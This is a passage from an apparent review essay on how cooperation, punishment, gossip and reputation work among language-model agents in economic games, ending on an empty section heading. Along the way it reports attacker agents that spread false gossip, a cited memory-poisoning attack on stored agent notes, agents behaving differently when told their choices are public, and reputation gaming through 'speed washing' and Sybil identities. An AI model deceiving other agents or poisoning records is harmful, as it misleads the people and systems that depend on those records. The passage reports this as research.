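| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
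| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The paper does not specify whether the human average of 18.3 covers both groups or only the one with sanctions. If it covers only the group with sanctions, the comparison is biased in people's favor.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did, while o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Every reasoning model (the o1 and o3-mini versions) contributed less on average than any non-reasoning model, although o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each had only one run.

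Every model had a lower ratio of punishments to rewards than people did. Llama-3.3-70B gave about 17 rewards for each punishment, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but each token spent on punishment is lost and also destroys three of the target's tokens.

Without punishment, an agent would earn an average of 40 tokens a round plus 0.6 for each token contributed. Given its contributions, GPT-4o would have earned 48.2 tokens a round without punishment, and it earned 48.1. Llama-3.3-70B would have earned 51.2 but earned 46.8, so punishment seems to have reduced earnings by more than 4 tokens per agent per round. High-effort o3-mini earned 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if no agent had ever contributed or punished.

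The agents chose their own group, so these results do not show that sanctions caused the high contributions. A model that tends to contribute may also tend to join the sanctioning group. However, o3-mini at medium reasoning effort always joined the sanctioning group and still contributed only about half its tokens.

### What later tests changed

*Corrupted by Reasoning* tested models between January and March 2025 that are no longer current. Later experiments have complicated both the contrast between reasoning and other models and the idea that agents benefit from being able to punish.

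In CoopEval, models without step-by-step reasoning also defected once the prompt told them to maximise their own points. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) found that goals had a similar effect in a four-player game adapted from Fehr and Gächter. Agents contributed something in 84.8% of decisions with a neutral prompt, but in only about 6% when a sentence such as "You take the option that leaves you the most credits" was added. Punishments also fell from 6.7 to 1.8 per game, as expected from the second-order problem if agents care only about their own earnings.

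Reasoning can still affect cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026) reports in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* that asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points. But the earlier comparison was between different models, so it cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the models' other differences.

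To find out whether punishment helps, researchers need to run the same game with and without it. Teo did this with six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The table shows average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens:

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 |
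| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Allowing punishment lowered contributions slightly at every size. Bin Tareaf found larger drops among small open models from several companies. Final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by more than half the endowment. Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions did not change.

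A ceiling effect may explain part of this. Several of the models that Bin Tareaf tested ended the game contributing nearly everything even without punishment, so punishment could hardly raise their contributions. Human contributions usually decline without punishment, which leaves much more room for punishment to raise them. A ceiling effect does not explain Teo's results, though, because all six models there had room to contribute more.

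A likelier explanation is that agents often punish the wrong players. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, 52% of punishments went to agents that had contributed at least their group's average. Agents that had just been punished contributed no more in the next round than unpunished agents. In Teo's experiment, higher contributors received more punishment at three of the six model sizes, although the 32B model mostly punished low contributors. Retaliation does not explain this pattern, since agents that had received more punishment did not then punish others more.

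Misdirected punishment can teach an agent that contributing is pointless. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, a Qwen agent kept its tokens in the last round, noting that the others had punished it heavily despite its roughly average contribution and that no rounds remained.

Making agents more willing to punish does not fix this. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, agents told that they were willing to "spend to make a point" punished more than three times as often. The average contribution rose by about 1.5 tokens, but the share of decisions in which agents contributed anything fell by 2.7 percentage points. Telling agents to contribute about what they expected from others raised that share by 12 percentage points and reduced punishment. However, this increase was about two-thirds smaller when the instruction came near the start of the agent's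 profile instead of at the end.

### A fishery where agents must discover the payoffs

In all these games, agents are told exactly how much they give up by contributing or punishing. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) withheld this information from their agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. The agents share a fish stock and must learn from experience how fishing and punishment affect them.

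In each round, agents choose how much effort to put into fishing, and a given effort catches more when there are more fish. Each agent must also eat a fixed amount. It then sees what a few others did and earned, and can give up some of its own earnings to punish one of them. The software does not copy strategies between language models, so an agent can imitate more successful agents only by reading about their results. Finally, each agent proposes a rule in plain language, and the group votes on which to adopt for the next round.

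The remaining fish reproduce fastest when the stock is at half the lake's capacity. In a lake that holds 100 units, the group can sustainably catch at most 5 units a round in the scarce setting and 15 in the rich one. A run ends if the stock collapses or an agent starves, so catching too little is also dangerous.

Gupta and colleagues gave agents either altruistic starting beliefs, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish ones, such as catching as much as possible while fish are abundant. They also tested mixed groups. They ran each combination of model, setting and starting beliefs ten times, for up to 50 rounds per run.

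In the scarce setting, groups running on larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started with altruistic beliefs. Groups running on smaller models soon overfished, regardless of their starting beliefs. In the rich setting, smaller models often did better when they started with selfish beliefs, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its rules as conditions changed and often lasted all 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 kept to cautious rules and typically lasted about 30.

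The choice of model made more difference than the starting beliefs. In the rich setting, it accounted for 28% of the variation in survival, compared with 2% for the mix of altruistic and selfish agents.

To see what was helping, Gupta and colleagues removed imitation, voting or both in groups of three of the models. The last figure below is not in their paper but follows from the averages they report:

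| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither imitate nor vote | 16.2 |
| Imitate successful agents | 17.6 |
| Vote on a shared rule | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

Groups that could only vote did best, lasting an average of 38.2 rounds when agents started out selfish. Imitation can spread overfishing, because agents that take too much may look the most successful in the short run.

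The study by Gupta and colleagues gives little evidence about the effects of punishment. When they switched punishment off partway through a simulation of simple rule-following agents, cooperation collapsed sooner. They did not repeat this test with language models. All the language-model groups could punish, so the results do not show whether punishment helped.

### Paying to punish an unfair division

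In the experiments so far, punishers belonged to the group that the free-rider had harmed. In third-party punishment, the punisher is an observer who has lost nothing. *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults in this role.

Two players earned 30 points together, and the first decided how to divide them. The split ranged from 15–15 to 20–10 in the first player's favour. An observer with 10 points of its own could reduce the first player's earnings to zero, at a cost that varied from 0 to 9 points. Each observer made 60 decisions, one for every combination of split and cost. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and each had a description of one human participant's age, gender and personality.

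The models punished more often than people did. People punished more when the split was more unequal and less when punishing cost more. Most models rarely punished an equal split, but punished a 16–14 split nearly as often as a 20–10 one. Cost affected the models less than it affected people, although the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to it than the other two. GPT-3.5 punished more when it cost more.

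Enforcing a rule like this can greatly reduce the players' combined points. With a 16–14 split and the observer's 10 points, the total before punishment is 40. If the observer pays 9 points to punish, the first player has nothing, the second still has 14 and the observer has 1, so the total falls to 15. The gap between the first two players grows from 2 points to 14, and punishment does not narrow this gap for any of the unequal splits in the experiment. A rule against unfair behaviour can therefore explain the punishment, but a wish for more equal outcomes between the two players cannot.

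Wu and colleagues also asked observers to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how strongly. Most models reported stronger negative feelings about unfair splits than people did, and the models' ratings predicted their punishments more closely than people's ratings did. Without these questions, both people and models punished less. The questions had a larger effect on three of the models than on people, and about the same effect on o3-mini as on people.

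The researchers interpret this as causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just reported a strong negative feeling chooses an action that fits what it wrote. To check whether any extra question would have the same effect on people, the researchers gave some human participants a maths problem instead, and those participants punished less. They report no such check for the models. In practice, asking an agent how it feels about a division may make it harsher.

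Observers may also punish to impress others. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents could pay $2 to take $6 from a player who had refused to share. They punished less when nobody would find out, but still substantially. Later partners entrusted punishers with 22% more money, so agents may recover the cost of punishing when others can see it. This would ease the second-order problem, but only for agents that later partners can recognise.

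Cross and colleagues designed these agents to imitate people, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-4o's default behaviour. All the agents punished when they had no individual personalities.

### Enforcing a bad rule

Punishment can sustain a harmful rule as easily as a useful one. Suppose six players have 10 tokens each, and whatever they contribute to a pool shrinks to 0.75 of its value before being split equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 7.5 tokens instead of 10. A player that keeps its tokens while the others contribute ends with 8.75 more than if it had contributed. But if each of the other five spends one token to punish it, it loses 15, which is more than it gained, so it does better to contribute.

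Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, tested this case with six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B. Some groups had no rules, some proposed and voted on their own rules every ten rounds, and some received fixed rules from an automated search for rules that worked well with a multiplier of 1.5. The fixed rules were to contribute all 10 tokens and punish anyone who did not.

The researchers then lowered the multiplier without changing the fixed rules. They scored each group on productivity, survival and harm, with higher scores better:

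| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Fixed rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The fixed rules went from producing the best results to the worst once contributing destroyed value. The agents that wrote their own rules could see the current multiplier and did better than groups without rules in all three cases. The fixed rules ordered agents both to contribute and to punish, so the experiment does not show how much the threat of punishment added.

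In 30 runs across three games, agents proposed penalties, including a 5% charge for low contributions, but never proposed or voted for a rule making members punish each other at their own expense. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to punish fellow members. In the public goods game, agents also had a simpler reason to avoid such punishment, since an overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds and each token spent on punishment made the punisher poorer.

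## How reputation supports cooperation when agents keep an identity

Players must spend tokens to punish a free-rider, but they keep tokens when they refuse to help one. If players know how strangers have treated others, they can make free-riding unprofitable through refusals alone, even if no two players ever meet twice. This mechanism, called indirect reciprocity, depends on reputation, which is a record or opinion of an agent's past conduct that is tied to an identity and affects how others treat that agent.

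### How often others must know the record

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled indirect reciprocity with the donation game, in which a donor who helps loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*. Every player has an image score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. Discriminating players help only recipients whose score is high enough.

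They found that cooperation of this kind can last only if the probability *q* of knowing the recipient's score is greater than *c* ÷ *b*. A simplified version of the argument compares two players in a population where everyone else helps unless they know that the recipient refuses others. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a player who always helps loses *c* and gains *b*. A player who always refuses loses nothing but gains only (1 − *q*) × *b* on average, because only donors who don't know its record will help it. Helping is therefore better when *b* − *c* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c* ÷ *b*.

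If help costs 2 and is worth 4, the threshold is 50%:

| Chance that a donor knows the record | Player who always helps | Player who always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

If the same help were worth 20, donors would need to know the record only a little more than 10% of the time.

Players must also care enough about later rounds. In the version of the game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), players alternate between the two roles, so a donor who gives up *c* points now can receive *b* points in the next round. If a point in the next round is worth γ points now, helping is worthwhile only when γ is at least *c* ÷ *b*. A known last round destroys cooperation here, as it does under direct reciprocity.

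*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes how Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested the idea on eight groups of ten Swiss students. Donors could pay 2 francs to give another student 4. Each student played under a pseudonym, six times as donor and six times as recipient, and donors saw every choice the recipient had made as a donor. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* reports that people in such experiments are more inclined to help those who have helped others. Donors don't always need to see the record themselves. *The Reciprocity Gradient* cites a 2007 experiment in which people acted on gossip about a partner even when it was unreliable.

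Like direct reciprocity, reputation is harder to use in groups, where no one can withhold a contribution from just one member. *Groups and scores: the decline of cooperation* tested several scoring systems on 192 people playing a group version of the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation declined.

### When refusing to help is justified

A reputation system needs two rules, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* calls the action rule and the assessment rule. Players use the action rule to decide whom to help, and observers use the assessment rule to update a player's reputation after seeing what that player did.

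Image scoring uses the simplest kind of assessment rule, which considers only the act. A scenario from *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* shows the problem with this. Alice always covers night shifts for her colleagues at a restaurant, while Bob rarely does, even when he has time. When Bob asks Alice to cover for him so he can go to a concert, she refuses. Image scoring counts the refusal against Alice because it ignores how rarely Bob helps others.

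Under image scoring, Alice loses a point for refusing Bob, just as she would for refusing a colleague who always helps. Suppose she gives up 2 units of payoff when she covers a shift and gains 4 when a colleague covers hers. If the next colleague turns her down because of the lost point, she has saved 2 units by refusing Bob but missed out on 4. She would have done better to cover for him, but then Bob would get his evening off without ever returning a favour.

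The same weakness appears in Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations. Discriminating players drove out defectors, but players who helped everyone then gradually displaced the discriminators. With nobody left to refuse them help, defectors returned and the cycle started again.

More complex rules also consider the recipient's reputation. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, compared four well-known rules in a simulated population of 100 players, with a benefit five times the cost and occasional errors. All four approve of helping a recipient with a good reputation and disapprove of refusing one. They differ only when the recipient's reputation is bad:

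| Assessment rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Simple standing and stern judging both protect Alice. Shunning does worst because anyone who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whatever they do, so bad reputations spread.

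These figures assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each player. When Pires and colleagues let observers hold private opinions, cooperation fell to almost nothing under a rule close to stern judging, but stayed moderate under one close to image scoring. This is probably because stern judging multiplies disagreements. If two observers disagree about Bob, they will also disagree about whether Alice was justified in refusing to cooperate with him, and therefore about Alice.

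Players can also avoid Alice's problem by choosing their partners. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* finds that partner choice makes image scoring stable. A player who stays away from defectors never has to refuse them help, so its own score does not fall.

### Stored opinions, gossip and cutting ties

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system that gave language-model agents this kind of choice. Twenty named agents running on GPT-4o mini met in pairs. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short opinion of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, updated a similar opinion of itself, and decided whether to keep the partner as a contact. It could also gossip about the partner to another agent, which might then change its opinion of the partner and drop it as a contact.

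The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments that a partner could repay or keep. Ren and colleagues then removed parts of the system. The table shows average cooperation in the last five rounds of five runs:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
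| Opinions but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no stored opinions | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

(The paper's text puts cooperation below 20% without reputation, but its own table shows this only when gossip is missing too.)

Gossip added little to the full system. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of it was positive, so it can't have carried many warnings about defectors.

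RepuNet is weaker evidence for indirect reciprocity than it first appears. Without gossip, agents judged partners from their own dealings with them, and cooperation still reached 81–96%. Most of the benefit could therefore come from direct reciprocity combined with the freedom to drop bad partners. Ren and colleagues did not run a test that removed only the ability to cut ties, so its share of the effect is unknown. They also described some agents as prosocial from the start, which made cooperation easier to establish.

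### Gossip among agents that never meet again

Zhu and colleagues ruled out both of these explanations. In their donation game, they paired no two agents more than once and prompted every agent to pursue only its own long-term payoff. After each encounter, the recipient sent the whole group a message about the donor in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read all past messages.

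The study tested eight models in groups with and without gossip. The prompts described a game that continues indefinitely, but the reported scores imply that each agent acted as donor only four times.

| Model | Help given without gossip | Help given with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
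| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The lower figures varied widely between the five runs, but gossip raised cooperation in all eight models, and direct reciprocity cannot explain the increase.

The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (listed first in the table) also responded to incentives much as theory predicts. They mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with gossip, and they helped more as later rounds became more valuable. Some of the other models kept helping in games with a known end. These results complicate the earlier finding that reasoning models free-ride more, because here they stopped cooperating mainly when cooperating did not benefit them.

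Agents can lie when they gossip, so the researchers added two attackers that always refused to help, praised each other and made false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. They could compare the complaints with their own experience, and they gradually helped the attackers less.

### Records passed between generations

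An earlier experiment gave agents records of past donations instead of opinions. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, twelve agents started with 10 units each and played twelve rounds. In each round, the donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. No agent faced the same partner twice. The donor saw what share of its own resources the recipient had given in the previous round, what share that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

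Vallinder and Hughes had each agent write a one-sentence strategy before play began. After play, the richer half of the group survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. They repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. Those models are now at least two model generations out of date.

Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it sometimes rose and then crashed. The initial level of giving seemed to matter. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, agents gave an average of 50–54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

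Showing donors only one step of the record weakened Claude's gains and removed Gemini's. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that donors can learn from a longer record how generous the whole group is. Another possibility is that agents used the longer record to recognise justified refusals, but this fits less well with the one late Claude strategy printed in full in the paper. That strategy bases the donation on a weighted average, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's last donation, 19% on that of the recipient's partner and 5% on the one before. A recipient that had given little to a stingy partner would therefore be marked down for both its own small gift and the partner's.

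It is also unclear how much selection contributed. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so the model may make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they could not rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem in its own experiment by adding a condition without selection.

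### How language models judge others

Agents that gossip or write opinions also judge others, so the rules they judge by matter. To identify these rules, Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which one person, the donor, helps or refuses to help another. The prompt included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the person asking for help, and the model had to call the donor good or bad.

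Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient, but they disagreed about refusing one. Older and smaller models tended to disapprove of the refusal, in line with image scoring, while newer versions in most model families accepted it, moving towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

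A model's small inconsistencies can matter as much as the general rule it follows. GPT-4o's judgements were close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of people who refused to help a recipient with a good reputation, and when Pires and colleagues simulated a population using its judgements, cooperation was low. Nearly all the models also judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested. A reputation system that relied on one of these models would include those differences in everyone's record.

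Telling a model what its judgements are for does not reliably improve them. When the researchers instructed models to judge in a way that maximises cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. In the simulation, this rule produces less cooperation than simple standing when reputations are public, although it is more robust when opinions are private.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, extended the question to public goods games. A player in a group of three may face one good and one bad partner, and a contribution benefits both. Wei and colleagues searched for assessment rules that keep cooperation stable and found that the most robust ones follow a principle they summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A good player should contribute if all its partners are good and withhold if exactly one is bad. Of the cooperative rules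 they found, only the 128 that follow this principle remained stable when the pool grew by just 10%.

Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in the same situations, 50 times for each. Both models generally approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whatever the partners' reputations. After reading background information on how reputation sustains cooperation, the models became more willing to approve of withholding when both partners had bad reputations. When only one partner did, they still approved of withholding in only a minority of cases, although this situation matters most for stopping free-riders early. The researchers conclude that these models are too forgiving to judge reputations reliably.

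That conclusion depends on a model in which everyone has the same opinions and reputations are either good or bad. Even in that model, some leniency is useful. Under 12 of the 128 rules, a population with too many bad reputations can get stuck in a state where almost nobody cooperates, and an occasional undeserved good rating helps it escape.

### Telling agents that their choice will be public

Reputation also requires agents to consider their own record when they choose. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested this with 1,000 one-round prisoner's dilemmas against strangers. In the prompt, they showed the agent the stranger's recent choices and a score from −5 to 5. They told the agent in half the cases that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous.

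| Change in the prompt | Increase in cooperation, reasoning models | Increase in cooperation, other models |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger has a high score instead of a low one | 53 points | 37 points |
| Agent's own choice is public instead of anonymous | 12 points | 4 points |

Both groups of models therefore responded much more to the stranger's record than to their own. The averages cover only five small open models, three of them reasoning models, so larger models may behave differently. The test also had no later rounds in which a model could benefit from a good record. It measures how agents respond when told that future opponents will see their choice. They may respond differently when watched by an overseer who can intervene.

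Jung and colleagues also report that reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time without any reputation information, compared with 20% for the others. This comparison is much weaker because it comes from only ten trials.

### Why a record alone did little in CoopEval

Reputation supported cooperation in the studies by Ren and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, but it was the least effective mechanism in CoopEval. CoopEval's agents used the records to identify defectors, and they defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they didn't reward cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Blank records occur only in the first round, so a general decline in cooperation in later rounds may explain part of this gap. In their written reasoning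 about reputation, the agents never mentioned reciprocity, but they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions 58% of the time.

This uncertainty is understandable, because an agent cannot tell from a list of past moves whether others will count a refusal against it or reward it for helping. In the more successful experiments, agents had some way to find out. Zhu and colleagues' agents could learn what the group approved of by reading praise and criticism of particular acts. Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents plain records, but new agents also read the survivors' strategies for using those records.

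The best evidence for this explanation is a further test by Zhu and colleagues, because it kept the models and the game the same. They replaced each written message with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. It was higher when the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative, though several models still cooperated less than with full messages.

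Other differences probably contributed to CoopEval's low scores. Its reputation games mixed six models, including some that often defected in the first round, whereas the other experiments used copies of one model, which are more likely to interpret a record the same way. CoopEval's games also had only an 80% chance of continuing to another round, while Zhu and colleagues' agents valued each round at 99% of the one before. Tewolde and colleagues propose testing reputation again with an explicit norm, which would show whether a stated judging rule is enough to make records useful in a mixed population.

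## Why deployed AI agents lack reputations, and what could replace them

In the experiments where reputation raised cooperation, each agent kept one name and the software kept its record. Deployed agents have no lasting name or record by default, because their operators can copy, reset or rename them. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation therefore cannot govern agents built on language models.

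### Eight conditions and what breaks them

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a feedback loop, in which ratings of past conduct affect who gets business in future. Drawing on biology, economics, game theory and earlier work on software agents, they list eight conditions that this loop needs, and match them to features of agents:

| Condition | Why reputation needs it | What breaks it in agents |
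|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Old ratings must apply to the party that others meet now | Swappable parts, easy copying |
| Continuity of behaviour | Past conduct must predict future conduct | Swappable parts, changeable personas |
| Repeated interaction | The same party must come back | Swappable parts, changeable personas |
| Memory | The party and the community must both remember | Erasable memory, easy copying |
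| Observability | Others must see or hear about typical conduct | Swappable parts, changeable personas |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad rating must cost enough to change conduct | Erasable memory, easy copying |
| Costly new identities | Renaming must not be a cheap escape | Swappable parts, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others must learn from seeing a party sanctioned | Erasable memory, easy copying |

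An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions, tools or stored notes and keep the name, so ratings earned with the old setup carry over to the new one. Changing the instructions alone can greatly affect behavior. Hu and colleagues cite research in which giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic.

Memory is a separate problem. A model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed while it is in use, so a sanction leaves no trace in the model itself. Stored notes can preserve a record of it, but the operator can delete them, and outsiders can plant false ones. One attack that Hu and colleagues cite succeeded 98.2% of the time.

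An operator can run a worse agent under a trusted name, abandon a name with a bad reputation and start again under a new one, or copy a trusted agent and alter the copy. Hu and colleagues conclude that rating agents is worse than having no ratings, because a high score encourages people to give an agent more important tasks.

### Which agents the argument fits

Much depends on what counts as the agent. The conditions come out differently for a bare model that starts afresh each time, an agent whose operator preserves its software and memory, and an agent that a firm sells under its own brand:

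| Condition | Bare model | Fixed software and memory | Firm's branded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | No | Yes, while the operator keeps it | Yes, the firm's |
| Continuity of behaviour | Only with the same version and prompt | Mostly | The firm can change it, but answers for the change |
| Repeated interaction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | No | Yes, but editable | Yes, the firm's and its customers' |
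| Observability | Only if someone keeps records | Only if someone keeps records | Through reviews and complaints |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | No | Only through its notes or prompt | Yes, the firm loses sales |
| Costly new identities | No | No | Usually |
| Social learning | No | Only if other agents read about it | Yes, among firms |

The argument holds almost completely for the bare model. An agent with fixed software and memory meets more of the conditions, and some designers want to build agents this way. *Synergy* (2026), a proposal for a general-purpose agent, argues that without a lasting identity, every partner is a stranger and no agent can build a track record.

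However, preserving an agent's software does not guarantee stable behaviour. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) starts from an identity failure in "Paul", a persistent agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then tested whether it mattered if the software sent the persona's instructions on every turn or only at the start of a session. Outsiders also usually can't check whether an agent's software has changed since last month, and its operator can still discard it.

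The branded agent meets most of the conditions because the reputation belongs to the firm. When a restaurant changes its chef but keeps its name, reviews still give the owner a reason to maintain quality, because the owner loses money if the food gets worse. Deployed agents therefore lack reputations of their own, but the businesses behind them often have them.

### Does an agent have to feel the loss?

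Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to having a body. People cannot copy or discard theirs, and they suffer when others shun them. According to brain-imaging research they cite, social exclusion activates a region also involved in physical pain.

Pain may explain why people care about their reputations, but the incentive only requires that whoever decides how an agent behaves expects a loss from misconduct. Suppose a travel company's booking agent overcharges customers, and they leave. The company rewrites the agent's instructions or changes the model, and the overcharging stops, though the agent felt nothing and may remember nothing. Similarly, in the CoopEval simulation, models that earned less became less common without learning anything.

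Agents can also respond when told to expect a loss. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment, the reasoning models helped more when later rounds were worth more. An operator can put such a warning in every prompt, so the agent does not have to remember it.

Sanctioning an operator works only if the sanction reaches the operator and the operator can control the agent. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works for today's services with identifiable providers. They argue that it works less well when agents delegate to other agents and the person blamed has little control. It fails when an agent has no principal, for example because someone abandoned it while it was still running. They expect agents to move in this direction, and point to agents on blockchains (shared public ledgers) that already control their own funds.

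They also answer several other objections:

- Companies have reputations without having bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that shareholders, executives and employees bear the losses.
- Models are becoming safer and more stable. That may steady their personas, but operators can still swap parts, erase memories and make copies.
- Future models may keep learning while in use. Sanctions might then have lasting effects, but the agent's behaviour would also keep shifting, which makes old ratings less informative.
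- Human identity changes too. People cannot be copied at no cost or reset to an earlier state.

According to the reply about companies, a company's reputation works because the people behind it bear the loss. If so, an agent's reputation can work the same way whenever someone identifiable is behind it. The argument then counts only against rating agents in open markets where nobody identifiable is behind them.

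### Why cheap names make newcomers pay

The problem of disposable names is older than AI agents. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied it on the early internet, where people could easily swap one pseudonym for another.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If players change partners every round, can see the record attached to a name, and trust unknown names, an agent that defects every round and renames itself each time earns 3 points per round instead of 2.

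Established players can prevent this by treating newcomers worse in their first round. A newcomer has to cooperate in that round while its established partner defects, so it gets 0. An agent that defects and takes a new name now gains 1 point at once but loses 2 in the next round. If *p* is the chance that it plays another round, cooperating and keeping its name is at least as good when 2*p* ≥ 1, or when *p* is at least one half.

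Dues hurt honest newcomers, who get 0 points in a round that would otherwise have given them 2. They also reduce the group's total, because a newcomer and an established player together earn 3 points instead of 4 when they meet. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with random partners, no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than one with dues.

Friedman and Resnick found that a large degree of cooperation can survive when new names are free, though it leaves newcomers worse off. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that cooperation collapses. *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2008) proves that sufficiently patient strangers can sustain cooperation using names that nobody can verify. Like the CoopEval theorem, though, that result only establishes that such an equilibrium exists.

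Dues may deter agents less than they deter people. An agent can build a good record by completing hundreds of small transactions in hours, then cheat in a large one. Hu and colleagues call this "speed washing". Dues for agents would have to depend on the money at stake as well as the number of past deals.

### Using many names at once

When new identities are easy to create, one party can also run many that praise each other or attack a rival. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

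Better scoring cannot fully prevent attacks that use fake identities. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation score can resist such attacks if it treats all identities alike. This is because, if a score depends only on the pattern of ratings, an attacker can use fake identities to recreate the pattern around the best-rated agent and put itself in that agent's place.

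A system therefore has to treat some identities differently, for instance by starting from those its users already trust. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes this for payments between agents. It limits how much credit honest agents extend to any part of the network, and an attacker can't raise that limit by creating more fake identities there. The attacker could still cheat up to the limit.

### When people can hide their identities

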